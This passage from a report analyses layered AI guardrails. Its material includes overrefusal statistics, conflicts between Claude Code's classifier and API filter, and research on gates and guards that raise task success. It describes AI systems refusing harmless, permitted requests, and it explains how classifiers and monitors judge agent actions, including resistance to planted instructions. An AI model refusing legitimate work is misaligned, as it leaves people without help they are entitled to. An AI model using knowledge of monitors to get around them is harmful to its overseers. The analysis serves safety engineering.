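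The output filters stopped at most two jailbreak replies per platform, partly because the model often declined by itself. The table understates the overrefusal of the full stack, because Unit 42 counted harmless content that a filter blocked but not harmless prompts that the model itself declined. However, the strict settings raised the measured overrefusal, and a customer could have chosen milder ones. Palo Alto Networks sells products for protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though it did not name the three platforms.

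### A university's policy assistant

Institutions often want an assistant to refuse harmless questions. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about the University of South Carolina's academic policies. It must not recommend courses, handle personal data or guess how the university will decide a petition, because these are jobs for a human adviser.

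A question has to pass several checks in sequence. The first check refuses questions on forbidden subjects before the system searches the university's policies. If the search finds no sufficiently similar passage, the assistant refuses and refers the student to an adviser. A later check corrects small violations in the draft answer and rejects drafts with serious ones. The answer must also cite at least one source.

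Torkian and Zhou report that strict guardrails often create "dead-end refusals", where an assistant rejects a valid question because it contains a forbidden term. For instance, a student who asks how to drop a recommended course might trigger the filter against recommending courses. So when their assistant rejects a question as out of scope, it looks for related policy text and offers reworded questions that the student can click. Torkian and Zhou have not yet tested whether students find these suggestions useful.

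Despite its name, a dead-end refusal of this kind is ordinary overrefusal. A single filter misreads a question, and a better wording gets through. This matters because the student may not think of that wording, and the alternative is to email an adviser. In a 2023 survey at the university, advisers took 24 to 48 hours to answer an email.

The published test is too small to show how common the problem is. The assistant answered 14 of 15 harmless questions, so the actual rate of false refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 32 percent. It refused 12 of the 14 questions it should have refused.

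A separate experiment varied how many sources an answer had to cite. Of 60 questions, the assistant refused 3 with no citation required, 4 with one required, and 6 with at least three required. Reviewers found unsupported claims in 2 of 20 answers written without a citation requirement and in none of 20 written with one. All these differences could be due to chance.

A three-source rule could still cause a real dead end. If the university states a deadline in only one passage, no answer about that deadline can cite three, however the student words the question. Torkian and Zhou require only one citation, which avoids this problem for any question the policies answer.

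### Conflicts between layers

Confirmed conflicts are few, and the ones described here all come from Claude Code. This may be because Anthropic documents the agent's error messages in great detail, so other products could have similar faults that nobody has written up.

In the most important case, a safety filter on Anthropic's API, the service through which programs send requests to its models, can block requests to auto mode's separate classifier. Claude Code has to send part of the conversation to the classifier with each command, and the filter may refuse this request because of something said earlier. The classifier then returns no verdict, which auto mode treats as a refusal. Anthropic says that "retrying will not help", because the same text will trigger the filter again.

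Suppose a security analyst pastes part of a malware report into the conversation, and the filter flags it. The agent can still read files and edit code inside the project, but while the report stays in the conversation, it cannot run any command that needs the classifier's approval, even a harmless one. If the task ends with such a command, the agent cannot finish it.

This fits the theory's definition of a conflict quite well. Without the API filter, the classifier would judge the command and probably approve it. Without the classifier, the user could approve it. Only the combination of the two safeguards leaves no way to finish within that conversation and mode. Testing the classifier on harmless commands would not reveal the problem, because in this failure the classifier never returns a decision.

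A user who is present can get out of the dead end by switching to a mode that asks for approval, or by starting a new conversation without the flagged text. But the user may not notice the dead end, because these denials produce no notification and don't appear in the list of recent denials. They also don't count towards the limits of three and twenty. In an unattended run nobody can switch modes, so the agent carries on with whatever else it can do.

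Earlier versions of Claude Code counted these denials and gave the agent the same message as for a genuine refusal. The agent would then look for a safer alternative to an action that nothing had judged unsafe. Since version 2.1.225, Claude Code tells the agent that the denial is not a judgement about the action and to move on to other tasks instead of retrying.

The same two layers also interact when a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, finishes its work, but here they don't cause a deadlock. The classifier reviews what the subagent did. If the API filter blocks this review, Claude Code still returns the results, with a warning that they are unreviewed and untrusted. Whether the layers deadlock therefore depends on how the system handles a missing verdict. A warning is safer here than it would be for a command, because the classifier has already checked each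 of the subagent's actions.

Settings can also conflict. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work, called "dontAsk", in which it refuses any action that would require asking the user. Some tools require a person to approve each use, and a company can impose this requirement on a tool that connects the agent to another system, such as a customer database. Both rules are sensible, but together they prevent the tool from running in this mode, even if the user has written a rule that allows it, so the agent can't complete any task that needs the tool.

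This is intended behaviour, and Anthropic documents it, so a careful administrator can avoid the problem, but an administrator who inherits one setting and adds the other could easily miss it. The backward search from completion would find the problem immediately if the workflow model included the human approval.

Instructions in the conversation can have a similar effect. If a user writes "don't push until the tests pass", the classifier blocks every push until the user lifts the restriction in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the tests have passed. This protects against an agent that wrongly decides it has permission, but it also means the agent can't finish a task that ends with a push while the user is away.

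Filters that rewrite tool calls can also undo each other's work. A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call, and it can change the call. Anthropic can review calls on its own servers, and if a hook changes a call after this review, Claude Code refuses to run it because the new version is unreviewed. The agent may resubmit the call, but if the hook changes every submission, for example by adding the current time, each attempt will fail the same way.

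That would be a livelock, although Anthropic documents only the refusal, not an endless loop. Auto mode normally stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict, but refusals caused by a hook don't count towards the ten. Anthropic advises turning the hook off or approving the call by hand.

One pair of safeguards comes close to a conflict, but the agent can resolve it. The classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, so instructions planted there cannot influence it. It also blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the command names the folder only through a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. When that value came from an earlier command's output, the first safeguard hides the information the second needs, just as clearing the session erased the record of the ID check in the account example. Here the agent can recover by writing the folder's full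 path into the command, which lets the classifier judge it.

### Outages that look like refusals

Auto mode refuses whenever it has no verdict, so a technical fault can look like a very strict filter. The table lists faults that Anthropic describes, none of which involves rules that contradict each other.

| Why there is no verdict | Does retrying help? | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's model is overloaded or too slow | Usually, after a few seconds | Outage |
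| Claude Code cannot read the classifier's reply | Usually, on the next attempt | Software error |
| The customer's cloud account has no access to the classifier's model | Not until someone grants access | Wrong configuration |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | Not until someone or something shortens it | Capacity limit |

A denial that recurs on every attempt doesn't by itself prove a conflict. An account without access to the classifier's model gets the same denial every time, just as the analyst with the malware report does, but granting the account access fixes its problem without changing any rule.

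Engineers can often tell these cases apart by the cause given in the denial message, but a count of denied actions mixes them together. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every request to the classifier fail, and auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until the user's login was renewed. Anyone who measured overrefusal by counting denials during that time would have wrongly attributed these denials to the classifier's judgment.

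## How can a conflicting stack be repaired without making it unsafe?

Deleting one of the rules is the quickest way to end a conflict, but the system then loses whatever protection that rule gave. Control engineers have developed repairs that keep more of that protection. Separately, AI researchers have built guardrails that help an agent find a permitted way to do a task instead of only refusing.

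### Priorities between rules

Under the veto rule, every refusal counts equally. *Design of nonblocking modular supervisors using event priority functions* (Chen, Lafortune and Lin, 2000) instead proposes modular control with priorities. Each supervisor has a priority for each event, and when supervisors disagree about an event, the priorities determine which decision counts. With suitable priorities, a system that would block under the veto rule can finish.

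In the account example, Rule A requires an ID check on record before an update, and Rule B forbids updates while ID data is in the session. If Rule A has priority, the agent reads the ID and then updates the account, which breaks Rule B every time. If Rule B has priority, the agent updates accounts with no ID check on record, which breaks Rule A. No run can complete an update and follow both rules, so the priorities, even if they vary from case to case, only determine which rule the agent breaks.

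Priorities do less damage in the refund example, where three rules each forbid one of the three ways to pay. If the company overrides the fraud team's ban on vouchers, the agent can pay and the other two bans still hold everywhere. *Priority assignment algorithms for resolving blocking in modular control* (1996), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives algorithms for assigning priorities, some of which always favour one designated supervisor. Such an algorithm can find priorities that prevent blocking, but someone still has to decide whether resold vouchers are a smaller problem than leaked bank details.

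Control engineers have also designed schemes that suspend a rule just before it would cause a conflict and restore it once the system returns to the point where the suspension began, so the rule holds most of the time. With guardrails, however, an attacker who can steer the agent into the conflict can switch the rule off. A rule against deliberate misuse is therefore a poor choice for low priority.

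### A filter that steers around dead ends

Adding another filter, called a coordinator, can remove blocking without weakening any existing rule. The coordinator refuses steps that lead towards a dead end. Wong and Wonham (1998), in *Modular control and coordination of discrete-event systems*, describe its aim as preventing conflict where it could arise while otherwise intruding as little as possible.

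In 2008, Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune, in *Modular Supervisory Control with Equivalence-Based Conflict Resolution*, gave a procedure for building such filters one at a time:

1. Build a supervisor for each rule, and simplify it by hiding the events that concern no other supervisor.
2. Combine two of the simplified supervisors and check whether the result blocks.
3. If it does, add a filter that keeps the combination away from the blocking states.
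4. Simplify the result, add the next supervisor and check again, until none are left.

Each filter must remove the blocking without trying to prevent uncontrollable events or depending on events that the simplification has hidden. Hill and colleagues prove that the complete system is then safe and nonblocking. The original supervisors stay in force, so the new system allows only runs that all of them already permitted.

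One test of the procedure used a model factory with six machines and five buffers that must neither overflow nor run empty. The first three supervisors worked together, but adding the fourth caused blocking, which one filter resolved. The largest automaton the procedure had to build had 136 states, whereas the full model had 13,248. But the resulting factory could process only five pieces at once, compared with six under a single supervisor computed from the full model.

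According to *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, engineers can compute a coordinator that makes the whole set of supervisors maximally permissive, meaning that it blocks only what it must. *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (2013) gives an algorithm for a coordinator that works on reduced versions of the supervisors. The algorithm starts with a small set of events and adds more until the reduced versions correctly represent how the full ones can continue. Hill and colleagues accepted a stricter filter so that it could decide from the current state alone, which avoids an exponential computation.

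A coordinator can't help the account agent as it stands, because the agent has no permitted way to finish its task. But suppose the agent could instead finish by sending the customer a link to a self-service form, which works only while the session is empty. Suppose also that the audit team's Rule C forbids clearing the session after an ID check. Once the agent reads the ID, it has no permitted step left. A coordinator would refuse the ID check, so the agent would always send the link, and all three rules would hold. However, this adds a new kind of refusal that none of the three teams asked for and that the agent's operators may find hard to explain.

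In Hill and colleagues' procedure, a filter can end up empty, permitting nothing, because the simplification removed too much detail or because of the order of the supervisors, even when the rules are workable. A team that gets an empty filter should try again with more detail before dropping a rule.

### One supervisor for all the rules

Joint synthesis takes the procedure that computed the release agent's supervisor and applies it to all the rules at once.

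Joint synthesis finds no safe, nonblocking supervisor for the account rules exactly as written. But to use it, a team has to state the rules as requirements on whole runs, which can expose an accidental restriction. The fraud team probably meant that the agent must check the ID at some point before the update, not that the session must still hold the evidence. Stated this way, Rule A no longer conflicts with Rule B, because the computed supervisor keeps its own record of the check, as Rule A did in an earlier version of the example.

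The restatement preserves both intended rules in full, which priorities could not do. However, the fraud team has to confirm that the restatement is what it meant. If the team wanted the evidence to be in the session at the time of the update, the restatement has loosened its rule.

The main drawback of joint synthesis is the same exponential growth that makes conflict checks hard to compute. According to *A Relaxed Framework for Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2015), this growth limits joint synthesis to relatively small systems. Teams also lose some independence, because changing one rule means recomputing the supervisor for everyone, and one modelling mistake can affect every rule. Such mistakes are easy to make when labelling events. The software foundation Eclipse notes in its synthesis documentation that the modeller decides which events count as uncontrollable.

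A company could use joint synthesis only as a design tool. It would compute the single supervisor to find out what the rules allow together, then keep running the separate filters and add a coordinator if they need one.

### Changing the task

When the rules really exclude each other, the remaining option is to change what the agent can do. Suppose the company builds a new tool, v, that checks the customer's identity on a separate server and returns only "yes" or "no". After a "yes", the session records that the customer passed but contains no ID data. If the fraud team accepts this as a check, the agent can call v and then update the account. The finished run vu satisfies both rules, and neither team has to allow an exception. If the agent clears the session by accident, it can call v again.

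Somebody has to build and secure the new service, and the fraud team has to trust its answers. The agent also loses information it might have used, such as the spelling of a name on the ID. A yes-or-no answer can create a new weakness, because a thief could try many ID numbers until one works. The tool therefore needs a limit on failed attempts.

Gu and Zhu's two-phase rollout, which let their release agent work safely again, is a repair of the same kind. Such changes often take more work than editing a rule, but they are the only repairs discussed here that can help when two rules are both right and together leave no way to finish the task.

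### Refusals that raise task success

A well-chosen refusal can help an agent finish correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) demonstrated this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If an agent cancels a ticket against policy, no error appears, and the airline's records are wrong when the task ends. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78 percent of the observed failures were silent errors of this type.

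Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short programs that check a proposed change against the database before it happens. If a gate blocks the change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs, and from 30.8 to 43.1 percent in a repeat with 750 runs. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though they did not repeat that test.

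The cancellation gate produced most of the gain. Among the five candidate gates tested together, it was the only one whose removal lowered success, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. The baggage gate refused 42 calls, but 40 of them were legitimate, and success was higher without it. Success was also higher without the gate on passenger numbers, even though all nine of its refusals were correct. That difference may be due to chance, or agents may sometimes get confused even after a correct refusal. In one task, the gates refused the agent repeatedly, and it failed all five runs because it never looked for a plan that the policy allowed.

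In the benchmark's retail tasks, the gates could add little protection because the tools already reject most forbidden calls. Success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with the gates added. The drop could be chance, but Reddy and colleagues traced much of it to a faulty gate that blocked corrected retries. They recommend leaving out gates where the tool already enforces the policy. This is probably the safest way to remove filters from a stack that has too many, provided that someone has checked that the tool enforces the same rule.

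### Explaining a refusal or repairing the call

LeanGuard, the guardrail by Sankar and colleagues, also checks each call against formal rules, but it had a different effect on the same benchmark. Across five models and three kinds of customer service, agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without a guardrail. The success rate fell to 68.9 percent when LeanGuard only reported that a call had not run. It was 70.9 percent when LeanGuard also returned the broken rule and a hint, which is not significantly different from either other rate.

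The two results are compatible. In Reddy and colleagues' test, the gates refused something in a third of the runs, and many of those refusals prevented an error that would have ruined the task. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls that changed data in only about 2 percent of their runs without a guardrail. Their guardrail had fewer failures to prevent, so the harm from its refusals was easier to see.

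Both versions of LeanGuard enforce the same rules, so explaining a refusal doesn't weaken them. But an explanation helps only if there is a permitted way to complete the task. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it, and no way to obtain that permission. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, even though the agents received full explanations. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75 percent.

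LeanGuard can also look for a corrected call itself. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, LeanGuard can change the 70 to 40. It searches a fixed set of possible edits, discards those that conflict with the user's intention, and returns an edit only with a proof that the rules permit the new call. The new call then goes through the normal check again, in case the situation has changed.

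Sankar and colleagues tried this on 1,613 recorded refusals. In 252 of them, the problem was the values the agent had supplied, and the program found a provably permitted edit for 88, typically in two milliseconds. An edit could not fix most of the other refusals, because the agent needed to complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval or not make the call at all. Most of the successful repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method.

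The agents never received these repairs, so the effect on task success is unknown. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the repairs would help, because agents that find the right call unaided may be doing better overall. The proof also covers only compliance with the policy. Whether a repair would be acceptable to the customer, such as a refund to a different card, depends on how well someone has defined which edits preserve the user's intention.

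### Telling the agent the next step

A guardrail that waits for a bad tool call may act too late, because the agent can go wrong before it proposes any change. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that follows the whole conversation. A language model turns the written policy into a graph of permitted steps, which people then check. During the conversation, a second model, the verifier, works out where each of the customer's requests stands in the graph. Before the agent replies, the verifier tells it the first required step still missing, such as confirming the customer's identity.

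Kang and colleagues call a partial run valid if the agent can still complete it in a way the policy allows. In supervisory control, the set of these partial runs is called the prefix closure of the allowed runs. They prove that a perfect verifier with the power to stop the agent keeps every run valid if and only if it acts before every possible first mistake. A guardrail that checks only changes to data can't guarantee this if the first mistake might be something else, such as a wrong instruction to the customer.

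On τ²-bench, they compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system of theirs that checks each proposed change and explains its refusals. The agent and both guards used GPT 5.4. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts.

| Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, permitted changes | 19% | 19% | 35% |
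| Retail, permitted changes | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| Telecom, permitted changes | 4% | 3% | 55% |
| Airline, forbidden changes | 75% | 100% | 92% |
| Retail, forbidden changes | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Telecom, forbidden changes | 44% | 49% | 72% |

The average share across the three domains rose from 42 percent without a guard to 62 percent with PolicyGuide. The largest gain was in telecom, where the policy prescribes long sequences of diagnosis and repair. Giving the agent the graph without the verifier helped much less. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, that version scored 33 percent, compared with 68 percent for the full system.

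PolicyGuide advises the agent but doesn't fully enforce the policy. It stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then lets later ones through until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the advice and repeats the call will succeed. If the verifier fails, the agent continues without it. PolicyGuide still had the lowest attack success rate in a test with manipulative customers, at 8.7 percent per attempt, compared with 12.5 percent for PolicyGuard and 20 percent without a guard. It costs about $0.40 per conversation. A builder who needs firm guarantees could use PolicyGuide to suggest the route and formal gates to enforce the rules.

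### Taking over when refusal is dangerous

Refusing can be unsafe. A car heading for an obstacle will hit it if a guardrail only rejects the next steering command. Classical supervisors can't help here because they can only block events, but control engineers have also studied supervisors that can force certain events.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to failure in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values after a failure. ReGuard learns to estimate

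V(s) = max over strategies of (min over future times t of ℓ(sₜ)),

which is how far from failure the system can stay if the guardrail does its best from now on. A negative value means that failure is no longer avoidable. This plays the same role as the backward removal of unsafe states in Gu and Zhu's procedure, but ReGuard learns it through trial and error in a simulator.

In the driving test, a language model received a text description of the road and chose between steering left, right or straight on. ReGuard, a model with one billion parameters, reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A short-sighted guard, trained on an AI judge's opinions of single actions, succeeded in 44.4 percent and failed in the rest. A version of ReGuard with perfect knowledge of the simulator succeeded in 85.2 percent. These figures measure how well each guard drives by itself.

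Pandya and colleagues also tested guards that intervened only when they detected danger. A guard that could only stop the car had the fewest failures, because stopping ended the simulation before a crash, but it did not increase the number of successful trips. Adding a good recovery strategy to that guard barely helped. It had learned to detect only immediate crashes, and by the time it detected one, the car often could no longer avoid it. ReGuard did better because it learned detection and recovery together.

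ReGuard gives no formal guarantee. It flagged only 56 percent of the proposed actions that it then failed to recover from, so it overestimated its ability to recover. It also needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm. Such simulators exist for driving, but a company would struggle to build one for everything an office agent does. In a simple shopping test, where the guard had to keep a cart under $50, ReGuard and GPT-4o without special training each succeeded with seven of eight carts.

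### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

Another way to repair a stack that refuses too many harmless questions is to have the filter consider how the model would reply. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that prompt filters cause overrefusal because they ignore this. A filter doesn't need to block a risky-looking question if the model would answer it harmlessly, decline it or add a warning.

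Li and Zhan's guardrail, OutGuard, reads the internal activations of a model that handles text and images, and predicts whether its answer will be harmful. On their main test with the open model LLaVA, it wrongly blocked 7.5 percent of safe answers and missed 5.5 percent of harmful ones. LoD, an existing guard trained to judge prompts, wrongly blocked 62.5 percent and missed 0.3 percent. When Li and Zhan retrained LoD to judge answers, it wrongly blocked 11.2 percent and missed 9.5 percent. So most of the drop in overrefusal came from judging answers instead of prompts, not from OutGuard's design, and the change also made LoD miss more harmful answers.

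OutGuard's advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. On a different set of questions, it wrongly blocked 21 to 26 percent of safe answers, depending on the model. On XSTest's harmless prompts, to which Li and Zhan added generated images, its overrefusal rate was still 58 to 63 percent, compared with 71 to 78 percent for the next best guard.

Removing the prompt filter also makes the stack depend more on the model. If an attack changes the model's internal activations in an unfamiliar way, it might defeat both the model's training and OutGuard. Answers can also be misleading when read without their questions, as Anthropic's riddle about "winter's breath" showed. A cautious builder could keep the prompt filter but use it only to trigger a closer check of the answer.

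### Escalation to a person

Escalation to a human guarantees the agent a way out, even if nobody has found the conflict beforehand. But if staff must follow the same rules with the same tools, they will get stuck in the same place. If they may override a rule, escalation is a form of priority, and that rule no longer applies in every case. *Hybrid computer-human supervision of discrete event systems* describes human intervention this way, as a schedule that switches priority between the operator and the computer. In the account example, a staff member might check the customer's identity by phone and then make the update. That satisfies the purpose of both rules, but it amounts to redesigning the task by hand for every customer.

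Suppose an agent serves 1,000 customers a day and each escalation takes a person ten minutes. If 5 percent of customers are escalated, the reviews take about eight hours a day, or one full-time job. If a new rule blocks every update and all 1,000 customers are escalated, they take about 167 hours, or about 21 jobs. Customers also have to wait, and human reviewers will miss most of the dangerous commands if they perform like the paid testers in Anthropic's study.

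An agent can also escalate at the wrong time. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failed runs of PolicyGuide. In ten, the verifier sent the customer to a human too early, and in the other eight, the agent failed to hand over when it should have. An agent that can always escalate therefore needs a rule for when to do so.

Escalation makes a permanent conflict between rules look like a heavy support workload. To tell the two apart, a company can count completed tasks and escalations separately and record which rules caused each escalation. If the same two rules repeatedly cause escalations together, the company should repair the rules rather than hire more staff.

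### Fewer filters or independent ones?

Builders disagree about how much overrefusal to accept. Li and Zhan would replace filters that don't account for the model's own ability to respond safely, and Reddy and colleagues would drop gates that duplicate a tool's checks. OpenAI, however, trains separate safeguards so that they fail in different ways, and Anthropic accepts some wrong refusals as a safety margin.

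The same disagreement arises when a guardrail itself breaks. LeanGuard refuses a call if it can't evaluate a rule, so missing evidence never counts as permission. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to let the call through, because they did not want software faults to cause new wrong refusals.

Part of the dispute is about numbers. Suppose one filter in a stack is the only one that refuses a share d of legitimate requests, and the only one that stops a share m of harmful ones. If a share h of all requests is harmful, the filter is worth its cost when

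h × m × (cost of a harmful request getting through) > (1 − h) × d × (cost of a wrong refusal).

When one request in 10,000 is harmful, m = 5 percent and d = 1 percent, the filter is justified only if a successful attack does at least 2,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, but an incorrect baggage fee does not. People who agree about a filter's error rates may therefore still disagree about using it because they have different harms in mind.

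The case for independent layers also applies only to filters that guard against the same harm, since one can then catch what another misses. Rules A and B guard against different harms, fraud and the exposure of private data, so their conflict adds no extra protection against either. Accepting the blocked updates as necessary for safety would be a mistake, because a yes-or-no identity check removes the conflict and keeps both protections.
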